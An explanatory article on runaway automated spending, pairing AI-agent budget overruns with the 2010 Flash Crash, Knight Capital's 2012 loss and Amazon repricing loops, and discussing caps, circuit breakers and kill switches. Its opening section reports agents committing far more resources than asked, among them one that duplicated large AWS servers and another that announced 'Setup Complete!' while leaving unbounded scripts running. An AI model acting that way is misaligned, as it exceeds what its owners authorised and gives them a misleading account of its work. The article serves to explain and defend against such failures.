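# Runaway automated spending and what it shows about AI agents with budgets

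## Budgets, limits and how spending runs away

Runaway automated spending occurs when software commits far more money than its owner intended and no person approves the individual purchases. The software can be a trading program, a pricing tool, a script that rents computers, or an AI agent. An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by taking its own series of actions, such as running code, calling paid services or buying things. Trading firms have dealt with this problem for well over a decade, and regulators have written detailed rules for them. People who run AI agents have mostly encountered it since 2023, sometimes when the agent had no spending limit.

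In a small, fairly typical case from May 2026, an operator asked an agent to join and index DN42, a hobbyist network for practising the technology of the internet's backbone. The agent had a deadline of the following week and full access to an account at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026), the agent chose five large servers with 48 virtual processors each, plus supporting services, then duplicated the whole setup by repeatedly applying the same template. The operator noticed a day later, when AWS charged the card $6,531.30. AWS eventually cut the bill to $1,894. People who discussed the case estimated that a $5-a-month server could have done the job. Lan Tian's *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (2026) also describes attempts to waste the agent's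 network traffic, so the agent may not account for the whole bill.

Nobody had told the agent to spend money, and nothing in its task rewarded spending. When software with a budget fails in this way, the question is whether the problem lies in the software's goals or only in the limits its owners set.

### Spending authority and the controls on it

Spending authority is the amount of money or paid resources a system can commit without a person approving it. It is often larger than anyone intended. The DN42 agent had no written budget, so its spending authority was whatever AWS would rent to the account and charge to the card.

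An alert is a message that spending has passed a threshold, and does not by itself stop further spending. A soft limit also warns when spending reaches it, but the spender can override or ignore it. A hard cap blocks further spending at the threshold, and the spender cannot override it.

Owners can easily mistake one kind of budget setting for another, because every kind appears as a dollar figure on a settings page. Lichtenberg (2026), in *This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens*, reports that Branden Jenkins, chief executive of the billing-software firm Maxio, caught an agent wasting that amount over a weekend. (Tokens are the units of text, each roughly a short word or part of one, that providers use to bill for language models.) The agent drew on a prepaid wallet, which ordinarily works as a hard cap because the work stops when the money runs out. But this wallet did not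 cap spending, because it was set to charge the card another $1,000 whenever it ran out (Churchill, 2026, *The token wallet that refilled itself*).

A cap can also be hard for a program but soft for the firm that runs it. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which governs firms that trade by algorithm, requires them to block orders that would endanger their own risk limits. A firm may still send a blocked order in exceptional cases, once its risk managers have verified the order and a designated person has authorised it.

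A circuit breaker automatically pauses activity when a measured quantity passes a threshold. Stock exchanges use them to halt trading when prices move sharply. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), the companion rule for trading venues, requires each venue to have mechanisms to manage volatility and to limit how many orders each member can send per second. A circuit breaker can also act on a count of repetitions. Under the rule for trading firms, a firm must count how often a strategy has repeated itself, and after a preset number of repetitions the system switches off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. The DN42 agent had no such mechanism to stop it from making more copies of its servers.

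A kill switch halts a system's activity at once, either manually or automatically. ESMA, the European Union's markets regulator, says a firm should be able to withdraw all of its orders, or any subset of them, with a single decision. To withdraw a subset, the firm needs records, set up beforehand, of which program, trader or client sent each order. The switch cancels only orders that haven't been filled. Completed trades still stand, much as a cloud server keeps costing money after someone revokes the password of the agent that rented it.

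In an audit, staff, outside consultants or a regulator check whether all these controls exist and would work. Trading firms under the EU rule must assess themselves every year. The risk managers write a report, the internal auditors (if the firm has any) check it, and senior management approves it. Auditors need to test the controls as well as read the settings. *Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper on the software that runs AI agents, describes a limit in its own system that looked correct everywhere an operator could inspect it, but that no code enforced. Only asking "what test fails if I delete the enforcement?" would have exposed the flaw. The mistake cost nothing because the system was running a demonstration, but the same flaw would have been just as hard to see in a live system.

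### Before or after the money is committed

A check made before the system sends an order or a paid call can stop it, while a count made afterwards can only limit the damage. The EU rule for trading firms requires both, as separate steps. Firms must apply controls to each order before it goes out, then monitor trading live with alerts within five seconds, then reconcile their own trading logs against outside records. Firms must also count every order towards the limits as soon as they send it. Otherwise, ten $90 orders could go out before the first was counted, and all ten would pass a $100 limit.

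Cloud accounts have tended to detect overspending after it happens. AWS's billing data can lag spending by up to 24 hours, InfoQ reports, and its budget tool uses the same data, so even an automatic budget action takes effect after the money is spent. The activity log records the launch of a new server within minutes, while the server's cost appears in the billing data a day later. An owner who watches for launches can therefore catch a runaway agent long before one who watches the bill, though in both cases the agent has already made the purchases.

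*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) catalogues 63 confirmed incidents in which AI agents overran their budgets. It argues that the alerts and software circuit breakers sold as remedies have a similar weakness, because they detect a paid call only after the agent has committed to it. It proposes setting aside a cautious estimate of each call's cost in advance and refusing the call if the remaining budget cannot cover it.

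Reserving money for a purchase in advance requires knowing roughly what it will cost. A buyer of shares can set the quantity and a maximum price, but the charge for a call to a language model depends on how much text comes back. Khan's default method therefore reserved four to six times what the calls cost, so an agent with $1 left could be refused a call that would have cost 30 cents. Forecasting the cost of a whole run, meaning one attempt by an agent at one task, is harder still, and *Bounded Loops* treats that cost as unknowable before the run starts. Since no one can reliably quote the total, the limit on a run has to be a ceiling that is checked at each step.

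### What a limit covers

A limit can apply to a single order, a run, an account or a whole firm, and spending can stay within a limit at one level while the total grows out of control. A limit of $100 per order still allows 10,000 orders of $90, which come to $900,000. A limit of $20 per run still allows an agent to spend $10,000 by starting 500 runs.

Wider limits catch these cases, but they can also stop spending that should continue. A cap on a company's entire cloud account shuts down everything else that account pays for, possibly including the website that earns the money. Trading firms deal with this by combining narrow and wide limits. The European Commission's rule requires a maximum value for each order and, where appropriate, controls on exposure to individual clients, financial instruments, traders, trading desks or the firm as a whole. The order limit catches a misplaced decimal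 point but misses ten thousand orders that each look sensible, which the firm-wide limit catches. For cloud agents, InfoQ recommends a separate account for each agent's work, so that the owner can forbid large servers there without affecting anything else.

### How spending escalates without a goal of spending

The simplest cause of runaway spending is a missing stopping condition, the rule for when a process should finish or give up. Without one, a failing step turns into a retry loop, which repeats the step without limit. Each attempt can cost very little, but at five cents a try and one try a second, a loop spends $1,000 in about five and a half hours.

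Some loops are much quicker. Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, retells a case from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Mandiant, Google's security consultancy. A financial company was using an agent to reconcile anomalies in its accounting ledger. The agent found a corrupted empty value, the tool it called to format the record failed, and the agent kept trying to force a correction. In under an hour, with no attacker involved, it made more than 15,000 paid calls, costing about $50,000.

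An agent can also finish its own task but leave a process running indefinitely. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), testers tried to draw AI agents into endless loops. One agent handed the job to two background scripts instead of looping itself, announced "Setup Complete!", and left both scripts running with no stopping condition.

Spending can also escalate through a feedback loop, in which two systems keep triggering each other. The same testers got two agents to reply to each other for at least nine days, using about 60,000 tokens. That is roughly the length of a short novel and a small amount of work for a language model, so the harm was slight. A similar loop between two programs that place orders might do more harm. Each agent completed its task every time it answered a message, but the exchange as a whole had no end point. If every reply counts as a new run, a limit on a single run could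 miss the loop entirely.

The remaining route needs just one system with an unlucky rule, one that ties spending to a quantity that the spending itself raises. Suppose a program rents one server for every 100 jobs waiting in a queue, and customers supply 1,000 jobs. It rents ten servers. Now suppose each server adds 50 maintenance jobs of its own to the queue. The number of servers, S, has to satisfy

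S = (1,000 + 50S) / 100,

which gives 20, double what the customers needed. If each server adds 100 jobs, the equation has no solution and the program never stops renting. More generally, if a fraction f of each unit of spending comes back as new demand, the total settles at 1/(1 − f) times the original need, and once f reaches 1 it does not settle at all. Close to that point small changes are expensive: moving f from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the bill.

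Some writers see such failures as early signs of resource-seeking, a tendency of goal-directed systems to gather money, computing power and other resources because these help with almost any goal. Others, including Khan, see them as ordinary control faults that a working limit would have contained, whatever the software was doing.

### Estimating the loss

A rough estimate of what a runaway costs, before any refund, is

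loss = spending rate × (time to notice + time to stop) + what is already committed.

The two times add up to the stopping delay, which runs from the first wrong purchase to the moment spending ends. The last term covers bills that come due after that, such as a paid call in progress, an order too late to cancel, or the rest of a month's server rent.

Two hypothetical systems each have a budget of $1,000 and an alert at $800. One spends $50 an hour and the other $50 a second. The same person watches both and needs 20 minutes after the alert to shut either one down. The last term is zero in this example.

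| | $50 an hour | $50 a second |
|---|---|---|
| Time from the alert threshold to the $1,000 limit | 4 hours | 4 seconds |
| Spending during the 20 minutes | $17 | $60,000 |
| Total when spending ends | $817 | $60,800 |
| Total if the alert arrives 24 hours late | $2,017 | $4,380,800 |

At $50 an hour, a warning is enough, with more than three and a half hours to spare. At $50 a second, the overshoot (the amount spent beyond a limit that was supposed to hold) is $59,800. A more alert employee could not keep spending within the budget, since nobody can read a message and shut down a system in four seconds. Only an automatic control can, as the trading firm Knight Capital found out in 2012. The bottom row shows that a late alert lets even the slow system spend twice its budget.

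The two real cases failed in these two ways. Mandiant's ledger agent spent at least $14 a second on average, so even if a person with the same 20-minute reaction time had been alerted promptly, the agent would have spent nearly $17,000 before they responded. The DN42 agent averaged about $270 an hour, so its operator had time to stop it but didn't know about the bill. If an alert had reached the operator when the bill was $100, the agent would have spent another $90 or so in the next 20 minutes at that average rate.

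These sums assume a steady rate, but feedback makes the rate rise. If the slow system's spending doubled every five minutes, the person's 20 minutes would cost $90 instead of $17, which is still tolerable. After an hour, the system would have spent about $24,600 and be spending $57 a second. An owner who chose an alert because the system was slow would by then have the wrong control.

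## Two trading failures that set the pattern, 2010 and 2012

On 6 May 2010 US share prices collapsed and quickly recovered, with no news to account for it. The Dow Jones Industrial Average lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and regained nearly all of them in the next fifteen, according to *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016). Regulators traced the fall to a program that was selling for a single investor and sold faster as trading across the market increased. Two years later the broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes because one of its servers had stopped keeping count of the shares it had already traded. An exchange's automatic pause interrupted the Flash Crash, but Knight had no automatic way to interrupt its own system.

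### A program that sold faster as trading rose

The fall centred on the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 share index and trades only on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's electronic platform. Investors who own shares often sell E-minis as a hedge, so that if the market drops, a gain on the futures offsets the loss on the shares.

Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates shares in the United States, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, investigated the crash together. *The Flash Crash*, a later paper by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes their report at length. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it already owned. The press later identified the company as Waddell & Reed. The company used a program that aimed to sell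 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or how long the sale would take.

Tying sales to volume is meant to keep a big seller small relative to the market. The program sells slowly when trading is thin and faster when it is heavy, on the assumption that heavy trading means plenty of buyers. That assumption failed that afternoon because many of the early buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within seconds and hold very little for long. Over the four days that Kirilenko and colleagues studied, these firms and the market's other short-term intermediaries never held more than 6,000 contracts combined, so they could not absorb anything close to 75,000. They had to resell what they bought, and each resale counted as new volume, so the program sold 9% of a larger total.

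Some invented numbers show how strong this effect can get. Suppose other investors trade 20,000 contracts a minute, and each contract the program sells leads to k contracts of trading in total, counting the sale itself and every resale. The program's sales per minute, s, have to satisfy

s = 0.09 × (20,000 + k × s).

If nobody resells, k is 1 and the program sells about 1,980 contracts a minute. If each contract changes hands five times, it sells about 3,270 a minute, and at ten times it sells 18,000. Past about eleven, the equation has no solution, and sales keep growing until the program has sold everything or no buyers are left. The same loop occurs when rented servers add jobs to their own queue.

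The real program sold about 35,000 contracts in the thirteen minutes to 2:45 p.m., or roughly 2,700 a minute. CME Group, which owns the Chicago exchange, told regulators that the whole sale took about twenty minutes, in a reply reprinted by the finance blog Misunderstood Finance (2010). By that estimate, the program sold the other 40,000 in about seven minutes, more than twice the earlier pace. Prices were rising by then, but the program had no rule about prices, so it sold faster when trading volume rose, whether prices were rising or falling.

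The program never sold more contracts than its owner wanted, but the owner had put no limit on what the sale could cost. Bart Yueshen, who studied the seller's trades with Albert Menkveld, estimates in INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash* that poor prices cost the fund between $98.6 million and $229.8 million, or about 2.4% to 5.6% of the value of the sale. A minimum price would have capped this loss, but it would also have stopped the hedging when the market fell furthest, which is when someone hedging $4.1 billion of shares most needs it. A limit on contracts per minute would have been better, because it would have slowed the sale without stopping it.

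### The five-second pause

By 2:45:28 p.m., the exchange had buy orders left for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. At its average pace, the program alone would have filled them in under 25 seconds.

At that moment a safeguard called Stop Logic halted trading in the E-mini. Stop orders are standing instructions to sell once the price falls to a chosen level, and one such sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. Before executing these orders, the exchange's software checks whether a chain of them would move the E-mini more than six index points. If so, trading pauses for five seconds, though traders can still enter, change or cancel orders. The market then reopens with an auction, as it does each morning.

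Trading resumed at 2:45:33 p.m. Duffy (2010), testifying for CME Group before the Senate banking committee, gave the reopening price as 1056.75 and said the contract climbed to 1097 over the next three minutes, a rise of nearly 4%. The pause had briefly stopped the market but did not change the instructions of the mutual fund's program, which kept selling and completed its sale during the rally.

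The pause also covered only one exchange. Trading in individual shares continued elsewhere, and some of the worst prices came after the E-mini had started to recover. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 at 2:46 p.m. to one cent at 2:49, and were back at $39.51 a minute later. The regulators' staff counted more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. In response, CME Group asked for similar pauses across all share markets, and US exchanges later adopted pauses for individual shares.

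CME Group credited the five-second pause with the recovery, because it gave traders time to put in new orders. Aldrich and colleagues are less sure, because they found that public reports of trades in SPY, a fund that tracks the same index, fell further behind real time from the start of the crash. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the reporting system began to label those trades as late, and the recovery began immediately afterwards. Traders may have pulled out because they could not tell which prices were current, and come back once they could. Aldrich and colleagues call this finding preliminary, and the pause could still have been necessary for the recovery but not sufficient. The pause and the labelling came so close together that it is probably impossible to separate their effects from one crash alone.

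### How much of the fall the program caused

The regulators' staff presented the sale as the trigger. On the day the report came out, CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton (2010) said in *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit" and described a nervous market that went into shock when the program started selling.

CME Group (2010) disputed even that, calling the orders legitimate hedging and noting that they made up 1.3% of the 5.7 million E-minis traded that day. By its count, the fund accounted for less than 5% of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall. According to *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012), the market-data firm Nanex analysed the fund's trades and concluded that the program never accepted a waiting buyer's bid and did most of its selling after the market had hit bottom.

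Nanex seems to be wrong about the bids. Menkveld and Yueshen, who had data from the seller, found that half of its sell orders were market orders, which accept the best available price at once. Nanex and CME Group are right about the timing, since the fund sold more than half of its contracts after the low. But the 35,000 it sold before then were still nearly six times as many as the short-term intermediaries ever held, and much of the total volume came from traders reselling the same contracts, so the fund's small share of that volume does not clear it of blame.

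Size alone doesn't explain the crash either. *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes* (Kyle and Obizhaeva, 2023) uses about 400,000 orders in ordinary shares to build a formula for how far a large order should move a price. The formula predicts a 0.61% fall from the fund's sale, but the actual fall was 5.12%. The conventional assumption, that selling 1% of a market lowers its price by 1%, predicts a fall of 0.03%. The formula doesn't account for how fast the seller trades, and Kyle and Obizhaeva think unusually rapid selling may have magnified the drop. If so, a good part of the damage came from the selling speed, which the owner had left to market volume.

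In 2015 the US government accused Navinder Sarao, a futures trader in London, of spoofing, which means placing orders without intending to execute them, to mislead other traders. The CFTC's complaint, quoted in Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters*, alleged that his activity "directly contributed" to the crash. Aldrich and colleagues tested this against every order in the E-mini market, millisecond by millisecond. They found a build-up of sell orders far from the current price, consistent with spoofing, but such build-ups had little or no relationship with later price movements. They judged it highly unlikely that Sarao caused the crash, and found the regulators' original account consistent with the data. One of Aldrich's colleagues, Joseph Grundfest, is a former SEC commissioner, as Fortune (2016) noted.

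Not all of these studies are independent of the official account. The regulators' staff drew on an early version of the paper by Kirilenko and colleagues. Two of that paper's four authors had worked at the CFTC, and the other two had been contractors there. Yueshen, whose work stresses that prices on different exchanges drifted apart before the crash, still says the crash's true cause is not understood.

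None of these explanations involves software that tried to sell more than its assigned amount. Kirilenko and colleagues found that even the high-frequency traders kept to their usual pattern as prices fell. The mutual fund's program also followed its instructions, but its owner had not considered what would happen if the program's own sales drove up the trading volume.

### Limits that act before the order

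In November 2010 the SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, usually called the market access rule. It cited the Flash Crash as an example of how fast markets can move, but it had proposed the rule that January, more than three months before the crash. The SEC's main worry was "naked" access, in which a broker let a customer send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name, with no checks on the way. Some brokers took the customer's word that suitable controls existed.

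The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) gives the example of a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If the broker takes two minutes to detect the fault, the program will have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million. A check on each order before it goes out could block them.

The rule therefore requires brokers to block orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset credit or capital limit. They must also block orders that look wrong in price or size, or that look like duplicates. With narrow exceptions, the broker must control these checks itself. It must review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply. The rule is still in force, and FINRA, the body that supervises US brokers, now lists crypto assets that count as securities under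 the rule's coverage in its *Market Access Rule* guidance.

The SEC's rule would probably not have stopped the mutual fund's program. The E-mini is a commodity future, which the rule doesn't cover, and the fund was hedging a $75 billion portfolio, so it could easily afford the trade. Each order was small and correctly priced when it was sent. A capital limit catches a firm that is trading more than it can pay for, as Knight Capital did thirteen months after the rule's first compliance date.

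### How Knight's router lost count

Knight was one of the largest US brokers, accounting for about 10% of all trading in listed US shares. It sent many of its orders through a router called SMARS, which split each customer's "parent" order into smaller "child" orders and passed them to the exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what went wrong with SMARS. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

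The fault began with an old function named Power Peg. While it was in use, a counter added up the shares that its child orders had bought or sold, and the function stopped sending orders once the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code so that another application could use it, and never tested whether Power Peg still worked. With the counter moved, Power Peg would send orders indefinitely if anything started it again.

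Power Peg did not run for the next seven years. Then the New York Stock Exchange announced a new programme for retail investors, to begin on 1 August 2012, and Knight wrote code to take part. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused its flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order that determines which code the router runs. Reusing the flag was safe only if Knight had removed Power Peg from every server.

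Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July. A technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to do so.

When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth server, the reused flag started Power Peg, which sent child orders in rapid succession without tracking whether the customers' orders had already been filled. Another part of Knight's system recorded that they had been filled but did not pass this information to the router.

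In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million completed trades in 154 stocks, covering 397 million shares. That is about 19,000 trades per customer order and nearly 1,500 per second. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owing about $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning. Its trades also moved the market. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by over 10% while Knight accounted for more than half of the volume.

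Knight limited its loss to about 7% of the $6.65 billion in positions by selling the unwanted shares and buying back the ones it owed. If an agent spends $50,000 on calls to a language model, its owner can't recover any of that money by reselling the calls.

The finance academic J. R. Varma argues in *SEC order explains Knight Capital systems failure* that the untested change in 2005 was the worst mistake and the missed server perhaps the least serious. There is a good case for this, because people will sometimes miss a server, and if the counter had worked, the obsolete function would have processed 212 orders and stopped when it should. The SEC's list of missed chances includes a retest in 2005, which could have revealed the broken counter, and a simple double-check in July 2012, which could have found the eighth server.

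### The controls Knight had

Knight had some warning before the market opened at 9:30 a.m. From about 8:01, other orders for the new programme, meant for pre-market trading, ran into the same fault. Before the opening, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 e-mails that named the router and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". Power Peg was a function that Knight had abandoned nine years earlier, and anyone who recognised the name could have dealt with the problem before the opening at no cost. But Knight had not designed the e-mails as alerts, and the recipients did not generally read them.

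Knight checked orders for errors when they came in from customers, in its order management system, and when it matched them internally. All 212 orders were genuine and passed. The router then produced the faulty orders, and Knight had no check between the router and the exchanges. The SEC suggested a simple check that compares the orders leaving the router with those that entered it. Varma objects that code called only by other code does not normally repeat earlier checks, just as a program does not ask for a password again in every routine. That is reasonable for a routine deep inside a system, but the router was the last step before Knight committed its money, and it created new orders that the earlier checks could not have covered.

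One control did apply to the router, blocking orders priced more than 9.5% away from the market price at the time the parent order arrived. It did not stop large numbers of orders at ordinary prices. It also did not apply to orders for the opening auction that arrived before the opening, which included the 212 orders.

Knight had a $2 million limit that should have stopped the trading. It applied to the 33 Account, an internal account that temporarily held trades Knight's systems could not match to a customer's order, and the unwanted trades piled up there. But Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order, and crossing it produced no warning. Knight already had software that shut down certain strategies of one trading group when their losses passed a limit, but it had not built the same thing for this account.

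Positions grew to $6.65 billion over 45 minutes, an average of about $2.5 million a second. At that rate, an enforced $2 million limit would have taken effect within the first second. A real control might have reacted more slowly or let through orders already on their way, but the loss would still have been far smaller. These estimates assume that positions and losses grew at a steady rate.

| Trading stops after | Unwanted positions | Loss |
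|---|---|---|
| 1 second | $2.5 million | $170,000 |
| 1 minute | $148 million | $10 million |
| 5 minutes | $739 million | $51 million |
| 45 minutes | $6.65 billion | $460 million |

Senior staff saw the positions building up at the opening. Knight's main tool for watching risk, a monitor called PMON, displayed trades only after they had happened. It sent no alerts and did not display the limits, so a person looking at the 33 Account had to remember that the maximum was $2 million. On busy days such as 1 August, it fell behind and gave inaccurate figures. The 33 Account also held trades from several sources, so staff who could see that the total was wrong could not quickly tell which system was responsible.

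Knight had no procedure for when technicians should disconnect a faulty system from the market, so they tried to find the fault while the router kept trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working and went back to the previous version, which is a sensible first step after most failed updates. This restored Power Peg, and orders with the reused flag now started it on those seven servers too.

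### Reviews that never asked about the router

The market access rule had applied to Knight for a year by then, and Knight had carried out the reviews it required. Before the rule took effect in July 2011, the compliance department made the first assessment with business and technology staff and concluded that the firm complied. They had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each worked as intended. They did not ask what would happen if the router malfunctioned, or consider that PMON could not block an order. Because a test of that kind can only find faults in existing controls, it could not find Knight's main fault, which was a missing control.

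Knight's written description of its systems at first left out one of its largest trading groups. It also omitted another desk until July 2012, even though that desk had made several erroneous trades in the preceding months. Some staff thought the firm's review procedures required them to judge whether a control was good enough, while others thought they only had to record that it existed.

Knight also had an earlier, smaller accident to learn from. In October 2011 it ran a weekend test of its disaster recovery systems using made-up data. On Monday morning the desk missing from the written description kept using that data to quote prices to the market, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight then restricted the system to market hours, made it stop quoting after a trade, and added a line about test data to a checklist. These changes made the same accident less likely, but a faulty Knight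 system could still send orders to the market with nothing to block them, and the next such fault cost about sixty times as much.

In March 2012 Knight's chief executive signed an annual certificate which stated that the firm had "processes" in place to comply with the rule. The rule requires a statement that the controls do comply. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error and that the chief executive and the eight senior employees who had signed supporting statements believed the controls complied. Correct wording would not have changed much, because all nine would then have certified controls that did not work.

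SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty, the first under the market access rule, and required Knight to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. Daniel Hawke, who led the SEC's market abuse unit, said brokers must look at each component and ask "what would happen if the component malfunctions". If Knight had asked this about its router, SMARS, in 2011, it would have found that there was no check between SMARS and the exchanges.

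### Stopping first or finding the fault first

The Chicago exchange's software halted the Flash Crash when prices threatened to move more than six points, without identifying the cause. Researchers were still arguing about that cause more than a decade later. Knight's technicians, by contrast, looked for the cause of the firm's unwanted trades before stopping the system. At the average rate, each minute of that search added about $148 million of unwanted positions, and their attempted repair made the trading worse.

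Pausing was easier for the exchange, which only had to stop trading in one contract for five seconds. SMARS carried at least 1% of all trading in listed US shares, so disconnecting it would have left customers waiting until the bug was found. A technician might well hesitate to do that because of some odd figures in a mixed account. Knight could have made the decision in advance, by linking the $2 million limit to SMARS or by writing down who could disconnect it and when. It had done neither, and SMARS stayed connected while Knight's staff looked for the bug.

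## Automated prices and automated purchases, 2011 to 2024

In April 2011, two booksellers' pricing programs raised the price of a biology textbook on Amazon to $23,698,655.93. Nobody seems to have paid that, but over the next decade shopkeepers, advertisers and a property company lost money to software that set or accepted prices. How much they lost depended largely on whether they had limited the price of each item, the total, or neither.

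### Two sellers and a textbook about flies

In 2011, a researcher in the lab of Michael Eisen, a biologist at Berkeley, went to buy a copy of Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly*, a 1992 book that was out of print. Amazon listed 15 used copies, from $35.54, and two new ones, from $1,730,045.91. In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, Eisen describes checking the page for days and working out how the sellers' programs were setting the prices.

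Once a day, the seller profnath set its price to 0.9983 times that of a rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's.

Both rules make some business sense. Profnath presumably wanted to slightly undercut every other seller. Eisen guessed that bordeebook didn't own a copy. It had far more customer ratings, so it could list the book at a higher price, wait for an order, and buy profnath's copy to fill it. The 27% markup would compensate it for the extra work. But each program based its price on the other's and apparently ignored everything else, including the used copies at $35.54. Like the mutual fund's program in the Flash Crash, each reacted to a number that its own actions kept raising.

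If bordeebook's price starts a round at B, profnath moves to 0.9983 × B, and bordeebook then moves to 1.270589 × 0.9983 × B, which is about 1.268 × B. After n rounds,

price = starting price × 1.268ⁿ.

When two sellers each set their price as a multiple of the other's, every round multiplies prices by the product of the two multipliers. Prices grow without limit if that product is above 1, shrink towards zero if it is below 1, and stay the same if it is exactly 1. Profnath undercut bordeebook by only 0.17% each time, so any bordeebook markup above about 0.17% would eventually have driven the price up.

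A $100 book takes about 52 rounds to reach the peak, or a little over seven weeks at one round a day. Its price passes $1,000 on the tenth round and $1 million on the thirty-ninth. A $500 ceiling would have taken effect on the seventh round, and one seller's ceiling would have been enough to stop both prices. If bordeebook had capped its price at $500, profnath's would have settled at $499.15.

Neither program had what Eisen calls a "sanity check". The price peaked on 18 April. The next day profnath cut its price to $106.23, and bordeebook followed with $134.97, still 1.27 times as much.

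Eisen mentions no sale, so this was runaway pricing rather than runaway spending. A human buyer who saw a new textbook priced in the millions would buy a used copy instead. A purchasing program instructed to buy a new copy, with no maximum price, would have paid millions of dollars for it.

### Goods for a penny

Prices can also spiral downwards. If both booksellers had undercut each other by 0.17%, the price would have fallen by 0.34% a round. At one round a day, it would have taken 204 days to halve, leaving plenty of time to notice, but at one round a minute it would have taken under three and a half hours. The same arithmetic applies to any seller that bases its prices on a rival's, including the AI models that now run small shops as experiments.

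On Friday 12 December 2014, between 7 and 8 p.m., prices of goods on Amazon's UK site fell to as little as 1p. According to Channel 4 News' *Online sellers badly hit after Amazon 1p glitch* (2014), the sellers all used RepricerExpress, a program that adjusts prices to match competitors and was described on its website as "risk free and safe in every way". Fortune (2014) attributed the fault to a "self-reinforcing loop". The company behind RepricerExpress was still looking for the cause days later.

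Sellers undercutting each other by small amounts are very unlikely to have caused the 1p prices. If two sellers took turns cutting the price of a £10 item by 0.17%, they would need about 2,030 rounds to reach 1p, or roughly one round every two seconds for an hour. Larger cuts would need fewer rounds, so a repricing loop is possible, but a single wrong value sent to every listing could also have been the cause.

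Whether a seller lost money depended mainly on who shipped the goods. Go2Games, a video games retailer, had about £358,000 of stock on sale at the wrong prices, its director told City A.M. (*Small businesses make plea to Amazon customers over 1p glitch*). Its staff were at their Christmas party, and once they found out, they held back the orders shipping from their own warehouse but couldn't stop the ones Amazon was shipping for them. Business Insider's *Amazon's Penny Pricing Glitch Nearly Ruined This Company* reports that Amazon shipped 220 of these over the next two days, after the fault had ended. Go2Games received £146.59 for goods worth £10,990.78. Stopping the other orders saved about 97% of the stock at risk.

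Amazon said it had cancelled the vast majority of orders at no cost to the sellers. It told sellers whose goods had already shipped to ask the software company about compensation. Richard Lloyd, who ran the consumer group Which?, told Channel 4 News that shops don't usually have to honour an obvious pricing mistake, and that under some companies' terms there is no contract until dispatch. For these sellers, then, the money was committed when a parcel left the warehouse, not when a customer clicked "buy", and Amazon's warehouse staff had no reason to check the price before dispatch.

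Some sellers reported much larger losses than Go2Games. One told the trade site EcommerceBytes (*Amazon Sellers Forced to Honor Penny Sales after Repricing Glitch*) that £100,000 of stock had gone within two hours, and a US pen seller feared losing $80,000. They gave these figures in the first few days, before anyone knew how many parcels would come back. The largest estimate, 75 million items and 2,000 sellers, comes from Feedvisor, a competitor of RepricerExpress, and appears in Business Insider's *Up To 75 Million Items Were Slashed To 1p*.

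Cancelling orders also hurt sellers. Customers left one-star reviews, and a cosmetics seller told City A.M. that its Amazon account rating had fallen from excellent to poor within hours. RepricerExpress had passed on an assurance that Amazon would not penalise anyone.

RepricerExpress stopped sending bad prices within about an hour, but that did not correct the ones already on the site. At 11:08 p.m. it told clients that it was still restoring their original prices. A seller who commented on the report by ChannelX (2014) used a quicker method, setting the stock of every affected item to zero after spotting one odd order. This worked as a kill switch because it left nothing to buy at any price.

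### What a price floor would have done

A floor, or minimum selling price, works best in a different system from the one that sets prices. If the only floor is in RepricerExpress, the program that has failed is also the one that has to enforce it. A floor at Amazon would still have worked during the fault. For example, if a seller had listed a £30 game with a £20 floor on Amazon itself, Amazon would have deactivated the listing when a price of 1p arrived. The seller would have missed an evening's sales of the game but kept the stock.

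Amazon already had rules for catching suspicious prices, but sellers could opt out of all of them at once. Days before the fault, Amazon had announced that it would end this blanket opt-out on 14 January 2015. From that date, sellers would have to set a minimum and maximum price for each product, or Amazon would apply its own rules and deactivate listings that looked wrong. After the fault, Brendan Doherty, the chief executive of RepricerExpress, urged sellers to leave Amazon's pricing alerts on, which suggests that some had switched them off.

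Many sellers disliked this. Another commenter at ChannelX thought that setting minimum prices on thousands of listings would take weeks, and a false alarm takes a product off sale. On the day the change took effect, the software vendor SellerEngine published a workaround in *Prevent Amazon from delisting your items* (2015). Sellers could upload a minimum of $0.01 and a very high maximum for every product, and Amazon would stop delisting their goods. Those minimums would not have prevented the penny sales.

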